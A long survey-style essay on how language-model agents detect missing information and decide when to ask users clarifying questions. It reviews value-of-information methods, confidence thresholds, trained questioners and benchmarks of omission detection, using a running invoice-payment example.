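Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, show that analysts can measure part of the discrepancy between a model and reality by experimenting on the model. They can vary numbers that the model normally holds fixed, or add random noise at each step, and see how much the results change. These experiments can't measure the rest, including the effect of leaving out features that nobody knew about, so analysts have to estimate it by judgment. A common shortcut is to add an error, such as 10%, to every prediction. Goldstein and colleagues consider this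 far better than ignoring the problem, but note that a model may be much less accurate for some inputs than others.

### Learning by acting

An agent can also try things to find out what it has overlooked. In simulations from 2018, a learning agent was initially unaware of factors that were critical to good decisions. It discovered them through its own actions and messages from an expert, and eventually learned the best way to act.

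*The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote for a competition, uses simulations to show how an agent can miss such discoveries by being too cautious. In each of the first simulation's 500 rounds, agents chose one of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or did nothing. One agent had a wide range of estimates for each project and acted only if a project was worthwhile even at its lowest estimate. It never acted in 300 runs, so it never got the data that would have narrowed the ranges. Another agent had the same ranges but picked at random among the options that no other option clearly beat. It scored about 670 on average, roughly the same as an agent that used single probabilities.

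These benefits depend on feedback. In a second simulation, agents made one decision and never saw the result, and acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. A third compared staying in a familiar area, which yielded 1 per round, with entering an unfamiliar one, which would either yield 2 per round or cause a single loss of 50. Exploring was worthwhile if the chance of a good result was above 84% with ten rounds left, or above 9% with 500 rounds left.

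The simulations only partly test unawareness. The agents knew about all ten projects, and the calculation for the unfamiliar area includes both possible payoffs from the start, so the agents mainly lacked good probabilities. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose work the essay criticises, objected that an agent may become aware of some new considerations without becoming aware of all those that could reverse its decision, and that it may not know how many rounds it has left.

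Both objections are strong for decisions about the distant future, DiGiovanni's subject, but weaker for a billing agent, which handles many similar invoices and soon hears from suppliers who haven't been paid. It could pay a few small invoices of an unfamiliar kind and see whether anyone complains before paying larger ones, although a patient fraudster might make sure the small ones drew no complaints.

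## Language-model agents that calculate the value of asking

A language-model agent can often learn a missing fact by asking its user. Each question takes the user's time, so the agent should ask only if the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. The value-of-information formula makes this comparison, but it requires probabilities and utilities, which a request such as "book me a flight to London" doesn't provide.

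One solution is to have the language model estimate the missing numbers. *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. REVOIR, a later system presented in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), allows open answers and takes into account that users may correct the agent's mistakes.

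### The calculation step by step

An ordinary program runs the calculation and calls the language model for most of the steps:

1. The model lists some hypotheses about the hidden fact, such as what the user might want.
2. The model gives each hypothesis a weight, and the program scales the weights to add up to 1.
3. The model proposes one or more actions. The program gets a score for each action under each hypothesis and averages the scores by weight. The highest average is the value of acting now.
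4. The model proposes several questions.
5. For each question, the model predicts what the user would answer if each hypothesis were true.
6. For each predicted answer, the model weighs the hypotheses again, as if the user had given that answer.
7. The program finds the value of the best action under the new weights, as in step 3.
8. For each question, the program averages these values over the predicted answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
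9. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it takes the best action.

The result is the usual value of information, less the cost of asking, with the model's weights as the agent's beliefs.

Suppose a billing agent gives an invoice a 95% chance of being valid, a 3% chance of being forged and a 2% chance of being a duplicate. It can ask the warehouse manager "Did the goods arrive?", which would expose a forgery, or "Have we already paid for this order?", which would expose a duplicate. Each question costs 1. The first has a 3% chance of avoiding a loss of 100, for a net value of 2. The second has a 2% chance of avoiding the same loss, for a net value of 1. The agent therefore asks whether the goods arrived.

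If the manager says yes, the chance of a duplicate rises slightly to 2/97, or 2.06%. The second question now has a net value of 1.06, so the agent asks it too. If the manager says the firm hasn't paid yet, holding isn't the better choice under any remaining hypothesis, so the agent pays.

The model guesses most of these numbers. In both systems, it estimates the weights, predicts the answers and re-estimates the weights after each answer, and nothing forces the new weights to be consistent with the old. REVOIR's model also generates the hypotheses and, in question-answering tasks, scores its own draft answers. Dong and colleagues fix the list of hypotheses in their guessing games and set the reward for a correct guess. The designer of each system chooses how to penalize asking a question.

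A bad guess can easily change the decision. If the model gave forgery a weight of 0.5% instead of 3%, asking about the goods would appear to be worth 0.5. The agent wouldn't ask, because the question costs 1.

### Counting the model calls

The calculation can take a lot of computing. Suppose there are N hypotheses and K questions, the model predicts one answer for each pair, and every estimate takes a separate call:

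| Step | Calls | With N = 5 and K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| List the hypotheses | 1 | 1 |
| Weigh each hypothesis | N | 5 |
| Propose an action and score it under each hypothesis | 1 + N | 6 |
| List the questions | 1 | 1 |
| Predict the answers | KN | 25 |
| Weigh the hypotheses again after each answer | KN² | 125 |
| Propose an action after each answer | KN | 25 |
| Score those actions under each hypothesis | KN² | 125 |
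| Total | 3 + 2N + 2KN + 2KN² | 313 |

The agent repeats this each time it decides whether to ask. With ten hypotheses instead of five, it would need 1,123 calls.

Combining steps avoids most of the model calls. Dong and colleagues use a single prompt to predict the answers under every hypothesis, and the model can also weigh all the hypotheses in one call. Five yes-or-no questions then take 17 calls: one for the starting weights, one for the questions, five for the predicted answers and ten for the new weights. Scoring the actions takes no calls because the designer sets the rewards.

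REVOIR uses five hypotheses and five questions when it answers ambiguous questions. With a small model, it used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, compared with about 2,600 for ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. REVOIR's count is still far too low for 313 separate calls per decision, so it presumably combines or skips many of them.

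### Results on four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- Guess which of 100 animals somebody has in mind. A correct guess earns 1.
- Diagnose which of 15 diseases a patient has. A correct diagnosis earns 10.
- Predict which of three flights a user would choose, given the user's choices in five earlier rounds.
- Buy a product from an online shop, after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

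The researchers compared the method with four simpler policies. The first never asks, the second asks a fixed number of questions, the third tells the model to ask when unsure, and the fourth asks until the model's confidence passes a threshold. They tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold.

The paper reports that calculating the value of asking matched or beat the best simpler policy in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. Its full results cover 12 conditions, with the animal game and the diagnosis combined:

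| Model and task | Value method, cost 0.01 | Best simpler policy | Value method, cost 0.05 | Best simpler policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, animals and diagnosis | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| GPT-4.1, flights | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Gemini, animals and diagnosis | 7.38 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Gemini, flights | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
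| Gemini, shopping | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The value method is best or tied for best in 9 of these 12 conditions. A separate table reports Gemini's results on the combined games at three more costs, where the method wins once and loses twice. That makes 10 of 15, so the printed results don't support the figure of 18 out of 20.

The scores for the combined games are larger because each is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. GPT-4.1 correctly guessed 76% of the animals and 78% of the diseases, which earns 7.6 + 7.8 = 15.4. It asked about 126 questions in all, and subtracting 0.01 for each leaves 14.14.

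The paper's text compares the value method's score of 14.14 with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. This gap of 2.65 is larger than the supposed maximum of 1.36 because that maximum is measured against the best of all the simpler policies. In this condition, the best simpler policy was to ask 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient, which scored 14.40. The value method came second, with only about 12 questions per animal and 8 per patient.

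The 1.36 gain comes from the separate table, where Gemini scores 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 and the best simpler policy scores 3.65. The full results for the same model, games and cost give 4.05 and 3.79, a gain of 0.26, so the two tables can't both be from the same runs.

The method did badly when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. One likely reason is that the agent picks the highest of several noisy estimates, which causes the same upward error as in nested simulation. Another is that the model's probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

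The results for flights are more convincing, because the value method did best in all four comparisons. The method is also more practical, because it needs only the cost of asking. For the other methods, the best number of questions and the best threshold varied with the task and that cost, and the researchers found them by trying several settings.

### When the user can correct a mistake

Asking first is less useful if the user will correct a wrong answer anyway. REVOIR takes this into account by adding the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting:

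$$V(\text{act})=\text{value now}+P(\text{correction})\times(\text{value after correction}-\text{cost of correction})$$

The agent estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its leading hypothesis. Suppose that weight is 60%, and a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A question or a correction subtracts 0.1 and would raise the chance of a correct answer to 90%. If the first answer is final, answering now is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct a wrong first answer, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 and asking first is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.88, so the agent should answer.

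This approach treats a wrong first attempt as harmless apart from the effort of correcting it. That is reasonable for an answer to a factual question, but a correction comes too late if a billing agent has already paid a forged invoice and cannot get the money back.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions with several possible meanings. For example, who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* depends on which version the user has in mind. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The agent's messages were free up to 300 words and the user's up to 150, a limit that applied only to REVOIR and the information-gain method:

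| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 | 5.0 | 0.493 |
| Ask until beliefs are concentrated | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Maximise information gain | 8.2 | 0.529 | 9.3 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 3.6 | 0.569 |

The scores have little room to vary, since answering at once scored 0.495 and a model that rephrased the correct answer scored 0.619. REVOIR's answers were only slightly better than ReAct's, so its main benefit is saving the user time when corrections are possible. In that setting, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods at six of the seven word limits tested.

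Extra reasoning didn't have the same effect. The researchers ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question as it had interpreted it, rather than to check that interpretation. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when it expected corrections, which can be sensible. But models also asked little when their first answer was final.

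### Learning a user's preferences

REVOIR's largest gains came in a simulated kitchen, where an agent has to make breakfast for someone with preferences it doesn't know, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the agent satisfies. The results below are for users whose preferences it had not seen before:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
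|---|---|---|
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |
| REVOIR with separate preferences and examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with whole profiles and examples | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR with separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR with whole profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |

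REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model, which satisfied about 44%. The 59% is for users whose true preferences were among the examples in REVOIR's prompt, so the 56% is a better estimate of how well it would do with a new user.

How the agent represents its beliefs made a large difference. One version compares six hypotheses, each a complete profile of the user. The other keeps a separate probability for each preference. Both use the same value calculation, but without examples, the version with complete profiles did no better than ReAct. The right combination of preferences may not be among its six profiles, whereas the other version can ask about one uncertain preference without having to guess the rest.

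### Other ways to decide when to ask

Confidence thresholds are the simplest alternative, but they don't account for the stakes. With a 90% threshold, a billing agent that is 95% sure an invoice is valid pays it without asking. The agent does this whether paying an invalid invoice would cost 100 or 1, although perfect information is worth 5 in the first case and only 0.05 in the second.

In one of Dong and colleagues' games, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. An agent using the value method asked four more questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. In an animal game with a tenth of the reward, the value-method agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though it was only 55% sure. The threshold agent took 17 questions to make the same guess. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification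 Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that report several uncertainty scores with each action, but these more detailed scores would still need to be combined with the stakes.

Choosing questions by information gain also does not account for the stakes, but an agent can combine it with a rule that takes its next action into account. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) did this for a version of the game Battleship. One player, the captain, must sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board with at most 40 shots. The captain can also ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board.

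The program generates many boards that fit what the captain has seen. It turns each proposed question into code, works out the answer on every board, and picks the question with the highest information gain. It then looks one step ahead to decide whether the captain should ask it. If asking would raise the expected chance of a hit from 30% to 40%, the program multiplies the 40% by 0.95 as a penalty for delay. The result, 38%, is still higher than 30%, so the captain should ask.

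Better questions alone hardly helped the weaker models. Llama-4-Scout scored 0.367 on a measure of shooting accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and choosing its questions by information gain added less than 0.03. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, the score rose to 0.764, higher than GPT-5's 0.716, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. The value of an answer depends on how well the agent uses it, and the weaker models couldn't turn answers into good shots. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or better shots, perhaps because it already chose both well.

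The program could calculate its probabilities because the researchers had written an exact model of the board. Nobody has an exact model of what a user might want, so Dong and colleagues, like REVOIR, rely on the language model's guesses. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies information gain to agents that use software tools. Its agent asks only when an answer should both reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of the tools.

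A third approach is to train the model to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help, so they trained a model with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer. The other rewards the model for asking when a request is ambiguous and penalises it for asking when the request is clear.

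Training avoids the long calculation at each step, but the result may not transfer to other tasks. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the fine-tuning method from the kitchen task to ambiguous questions, the adapted version scored lower than answering without asking. This is weak evidence against training in general, because they had few training examples and changed part of the method.

An agent doesn't need to ask if one action is acceptable under every hypothesis. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases a rule on this that needs no probabilities. The agent should act if some action suits every preference the user might have, ask if each preference can be met but no single action suits them all, and propose the smallest permitted change to the request if nothing can satisfy it. The rule is easy to apply, but a billing agent following it would ask even if the chance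 of forgery were one in a million.

In REVOIR's tests, direct answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with some reasoning scored higher than every method that asked questions. These answers covered several possible meanings of a question, for example by naming four actors who had played Santa, and the scoring didn't penalise long answers. A user may be happy to read four names, but a billing agent has to choose between paying an invoice and holding it.

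The software around a model also affects how often it asks the user questions. In tests that gave coding agents vague instructions, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex software as in OpenCode, an alternative. The paper suggests that the difference comes from whether the software includes an explicit tool for asking. Before having an agent calculate the value of asking, a developer should therefore check that it has an easy way to ask.

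### OpenAI's guidance for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, has recommended something close to a test of decision relevance. In the February version, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The passage leaves the model to judge when a question is appropriate and doesn't describe a calculation.

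The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. An agent that follows this advice would look for the answer in the context it already has, which usually takes less effort than asking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in practice.

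### Where the calculation can go wrong

REVOIR has been tested only on simulated users, who may be more helpful than real ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in some of their planning tasks and compared them with a language model in the same role. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the language model's. So an agent that expects every correction to explain the mistake will act too soon.

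Real users may also leave the agent's mistakes uncorrected. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user had rejected the answer. Some of the answers they would have accepted were wrong for the meaning the user had in mind.

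Another weakness is that, in ordinary use, the agent's list of hypotheses may omit the correct one. Dong and colleagues limit the agent to questions with a closed set of answers, and the correct animal or disease is always on its list. When a possibility is missing from the list, such as altered bank details, the agent will see no value in asking about it. REVOIR can revise its hypotheses after each answer, but it must first find another question worth asking.

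Both systems also look only one step ahead, so they can miss facts that matter in combination. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that plans shared rides for two vehicles without knowing that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes. Based on the firm's records alone, the same plan is best with or without this limit, so a one-step calculation would assign no value to asking about it. But once the agent knows the other hidden facts, the safest plan it can choose without knowing the limit could still be about 14% worse than the best one.

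Finally, someone has to set the utilities and the cost of a question. Dong and colleagues made a diagnosis worth ten times as much as an animal and gave every question the same cost, although a tenth question probably annoys a user more than the first. In the invoice example, the agent asks both questions at a cost of 1 each, only the first at 2.5, and neither at 4. A firm could estimate the cost from the manager's time and the losses from past invoices, but other conversations have no such basis for the numbers. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that the value of information doesn't directly apply when an agent gathers information without a particular decision in view.

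## Whether language models notice that information is missing

A language-model agent can calculate the value of a missing fact only if it notices that the fact is missing. Researchers have tested several of the abilities this requires, including spotting a deleted line and holding back when a necessary fact is absent. Models did poorly on most of the tests, although many of the models were small or are now old.

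### Spotting what has been left out

The simplest test gives a model a document and a copy with some lines deleted, and asks it which lines are gone. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tried this with 14 models on poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from the website GitHub, deleting about a tenth of the lines. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises a model both for overlooking deleted lines and for listing lines that are still there. These are some of the results:

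| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Models detect added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the texts, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

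Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input a model uses for each word it writes. A model can attend to a line that was added to the copy, but not to one that was deleted. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader.

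Whatever causes models to overlook missing information, marking it explicitly is useful for a billing agent. The model can read the line "delivery confirmation: not received", but a file that never mentions a confirmation contains no text showing that one is missing.

The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models in mid-2026, and current models may do far better. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all these tasks, and many agents can now write and run one. But the program needs the complete original for comparison, which an agent usually doesn't have.

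More recent evidence comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" write notes from recorded consultations and a second model, the judge, checks each note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error. Across eight designs, the judges scored the note with the error lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

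Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically didn't make the judges usable for finding omissions. A companion paper, *One note in three* (2026), limits its claim about rewording to judges that use the usual amount of reasoning, so judges that reason for longer might do better.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts that the transcript establishes, then check whether each one is in the note. Listing and checking in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Using a single prompt for both caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the deleted fact again somewhere else.

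Larger models don't necessarily notice missing information reliably. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model reviewed answer keys for vocabulary questions. They caught 71–86% of the wrong entries researchers had added, but the smaller two restored only 10% and 15% of the correct entries researchers had deleted. The largest restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each complete key.

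### When a missing entry means "no"

Suppose a billing agent receives an invoice, searches the firm's payment records for an earlier payment on the same order, and finds none. If the search covered every payment, the invoice can't be a duplicate. If it covered half of them, the chance of a duplicate falls from 2% to about 1%. Since paying a duplicate loses 100, finishing the search would still be worth about 1. An agent that mistook the partial search for a complete one would value finishing it at zero.

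*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this mistake. Its benchmark, CROWN-QA, uses pairs of examples that differ only in how much the evidence covers. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, none of which matches. The right answer is no when the titles come from the conference's "master index", and "unknown" when they come from its "highlights digest".

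This design shows when a model is answering from habit, because always answering "no" or always answering "unknown" gets exactly one answer right in each pair. Min and colleagues use *over-closure* for concluding "no" when the record doesn't cover the question, and *under-closure* for answering "unknown" when it does.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the rule** | | | |
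| Over-closure | 37.2% | 40.8% | 76.0% |
| Under-closure | 21.6% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Both answers in a pair right | 42.8% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| **With the rule and step-by-step reasoning** | | | |
| Both answers right, all pairs | 68.1% | 79.8% | 70.9% |
| Both right, source states whether it is complete | 94.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Both right, source only implies it | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |

The last two rows cover pairs of a complete record and a partial one. When the source states whether a record is complete, models that know the rule almost always apply it correctly. When they must infer this from a phrase such as "highlights digest", they treat nearly every record as complete. Across four ways of prompting, they were right about 82–100% of the complete records that required this inference, but only 0–28% of the partial ones.

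Instructions to be careful often reduced one error but increased the other. When Qwen reviewed its own first answer, over-closure fell from 26.9% to 8.8%, but under-closure rose from 13.2% to 42.3%.

The pattern also appeared with real lists of conference papers. When given the rule and asked to reason step by step, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about every complete list but only 28% of the partial ones. Qwen, given the rule but not asked to reason, answered "unknown" every time, even when the list was complete.

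All three models are small, and larger ones may be better at inferring what a source covers. Developers can avoid relying on that inference by having the search tool report how much it searched, for example "searched 20 of 3,400 payments".

### Judging whether there is enough information

An agent also has to judge whether the facts it has are enough for the task. The obvious way is to ask the model directly. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ask it instead to name what is missing, then check the answer:

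1. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, states five times what information the text lacks.
2. A program picks the statement closest in meaning to the others.
3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, looks for that information in the text. If it finds the information, the text is sufficient. Otherwise it is not.

The repetition matters because single answers are unreliable. When asked how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, the model judged the same news report sufficient in one run and insufficient in another.

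The method did best on questions that require inference. On questions about BBC articles, it was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for asking the model directly and 66.9% for telling it to either answer or say the question can't be answered. But the method did worse than asking directly on SQuAD v2 (69.5% against 82.9%) and FaithEval (57.6% against 78.1%).

Jain and Garimella explain that these two benchmarks require the text to state the answer explicitly. In one example, the question was what teachers are at high risk of. The benchmark's creators had deleted a sentence about burnout, but the method accepted stress as an answer because the text still described it as an occupational hazard. With a stricter final check, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval. The FaithEval result is weak evidence because none of the texts used were sufficient, so a checker that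 always answered "insufficient" would have scored 100%.

How strictly an agent checks for missing information should depend on the decision it is making. "The goods arrived last week" is enough to show that a supplier delivered, but not enough to work out whether the firm can still claim a discount for paying within ten days.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 medical exam questions to study how confident models are when clinical information is uncertain. In one test, the researchers added warnings that details might be missing, without removing any. The warnings had little effect. GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 91% without a warning to 90% with the strongest one, although it answered only about 80% of the questions correctly. GPT-5's fell from 81% to 80%, slightly below its accuracy.

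In another test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Few models chose it:

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 97% | 82.8% |

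Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognise missing clinical information, but neither test removes any information about a patient. The questions with warnings were as complete as before, so a model that had read them had good reason to stay confident. In the other test, a model might identify the right answer and find that it isn't listed, in which case "insufficient information" would be a poor description of the problem.

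The results suggest that models tend to pick one of the ordinary options when they could decline. That would be a problem in a billing agent, which should sometimes hold a payment. Newer models aren't always better at declining. GPT-5 declined half as often as GPT-4o, though it was much less likely to be wrong with high confidence.

### Whether uncertainty grows as information disappears

A model might give more varied answers because information is missing, even if it doesn't mention the gap. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tests this idea with a standard from the statistics of missing data.

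The standard comes from *multiple imputation*, a method that Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book. The analyst makes several copies of the data, fills in (imputes) the gaps in each copy with different plausible values, and combines the results. If the results differ widely between copies, the missing values matter a lot.

Take the 100 past invoices of which clerks read 80 and found 4 invalid. If the agent filled in the most likely value, "valid", for each of the 20 unread invoices, it would get an overall rate of 4%, with no sign that a fifth of the data was guesswork. Suppose it instead draws random values for the unread invoices, assuming they are like the checked ones, and repeats this five times. If the draws contain 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0 invalid invoices, the overall rates are 4%, 5%, 6%, 6% and 4%, for an average of 5%. Rubin's rule for the total variance is:

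$$T=\bar U+\left(1+\tfrac1m\right)B$$

Ū is the average sampling variance within a completed copy, B is the variance between the copies' results, and m is the number of copies. In squared percentage points, Ū is about 4.74 and B is 1, so the total variance T is about 5.94 and the standard error is 2.44 points. The missing invoices account for 1.2 of the 5.94, or about 20%. Treating a single completed copy as real data would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is too small. If the unread invoices are worse than the checked ones, the rule can't detect it, because the draws assume that they aren't.

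Van Buuren applies the same reasoning to a language model that answers a question several times without all the relevant context. Each answer depends on a guess about the missing context, so it is like the result from one completed copy of a dataset. If the missing context matters, the answers should differ. Because the answers are words, van Buuren measures their spread with entropy instead of variance.

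To test this, van Buuren gave GPT-4o mini 400 questions about short passages and sampled ten answers to each with the full passage, with shortened versions and with no passage. Entropy rose steadily as the passage got shorter, but confidence, measured as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, fell much more slowly. On 148 questions that the full passage settled, the model was right 5% of the time without the passage, yet an average of 52% of its samples still agreed on one answer.

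Entropy predicted accuracy only moderately well. When the model saw half of each passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and confidence explained 19%.

A more serious problem is that for 41 of the 400 questions (10.2%), the model answered correctly with the passage but consistently gave the same wrong answer without it. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for, it answered "American Football Conference" when given a passage about the Super Bowl, but kept answering "Asian Football Confederation" without the passage. The entropy of its answers was zero, so sampling gave no sign that anything was missing.

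For another 54 questions, the model gave the right answer every time, with or without the passage. An agent that saw only the answers given without the passage couldn't tell these two groups apart, and those answers were consistently wrong for 43% of the 95 questions in the two groups. Agreement between samples is therefore poor evidence that an agent has all the facts it needs. Ten samples might all call an invoice valid because each assumes the missing details are ordinary, just as the agent above filled in "valid" for every unread invoice.

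GPT-4o mini is small and old by current standards, so newer models may have a different error rate. But more samples can't fix the problem in any model that makes the same wrong assumption every time. Naming the alternatives may help, for example by asking what "AFC" would mean in American football. A different answer would show that the context matters, but the agent has to generate the alternative first.

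Other researchers have used language models to fill gaps in tables directly. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, deleted values from 20 public datasets and compared five language models with six standard methods. They made the gaps completely at random, at random or not at random, in the last case by making high values the most likely to go missing. The table gives the average error as a fraction of each column's range, with 20% of values missing:

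| Method | Completely at random | At random | Not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.308 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.425 |
| MICE, a standard statistical method | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.475 |

All eleven methods made their largest errors when values were missing not at random, which is unsurprising because the remaining values were too low on average.

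Gemini and Claude filled in missing values better than the standard methods overall, but probably in part because they had seen these well-known datasets in training. On nine artificial datasets that no model could have seen, MICE did better than the language models. A firm's private invoices are also new to the model, though unlike the artificial datasets they have meaningful column names. The language models filled each gap only once, with almost no randomness, so their estimates gave no indication of how uncertain they were.

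### Acting without the necessary fact

An agent that notices a gap may still act as if it hadn't. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this by removing the most important fact of all, what the user wants. They took 400 moments from the middle of simulated household tasks, science experiments and shopping trips, and replaced the description of the task with "xxxx". The models could still see their earlier actions and the current situation, and the instructions allowed them to ask the user a question instead of acting. These are the shares of responses in which they acted anyway:

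| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

GPT-5.6-Sol dates from July 2026 and used high reasoning effort, so this result is more likely to apply to current models than the others here. Some of the other responses neither acted nor asked a question. The stronger models generally asked more often, but all of them rarely asked while shopping. GPT-5.6-Sol asked in 5.4% of its shopping responses, and the two Qwen3 models never asked.

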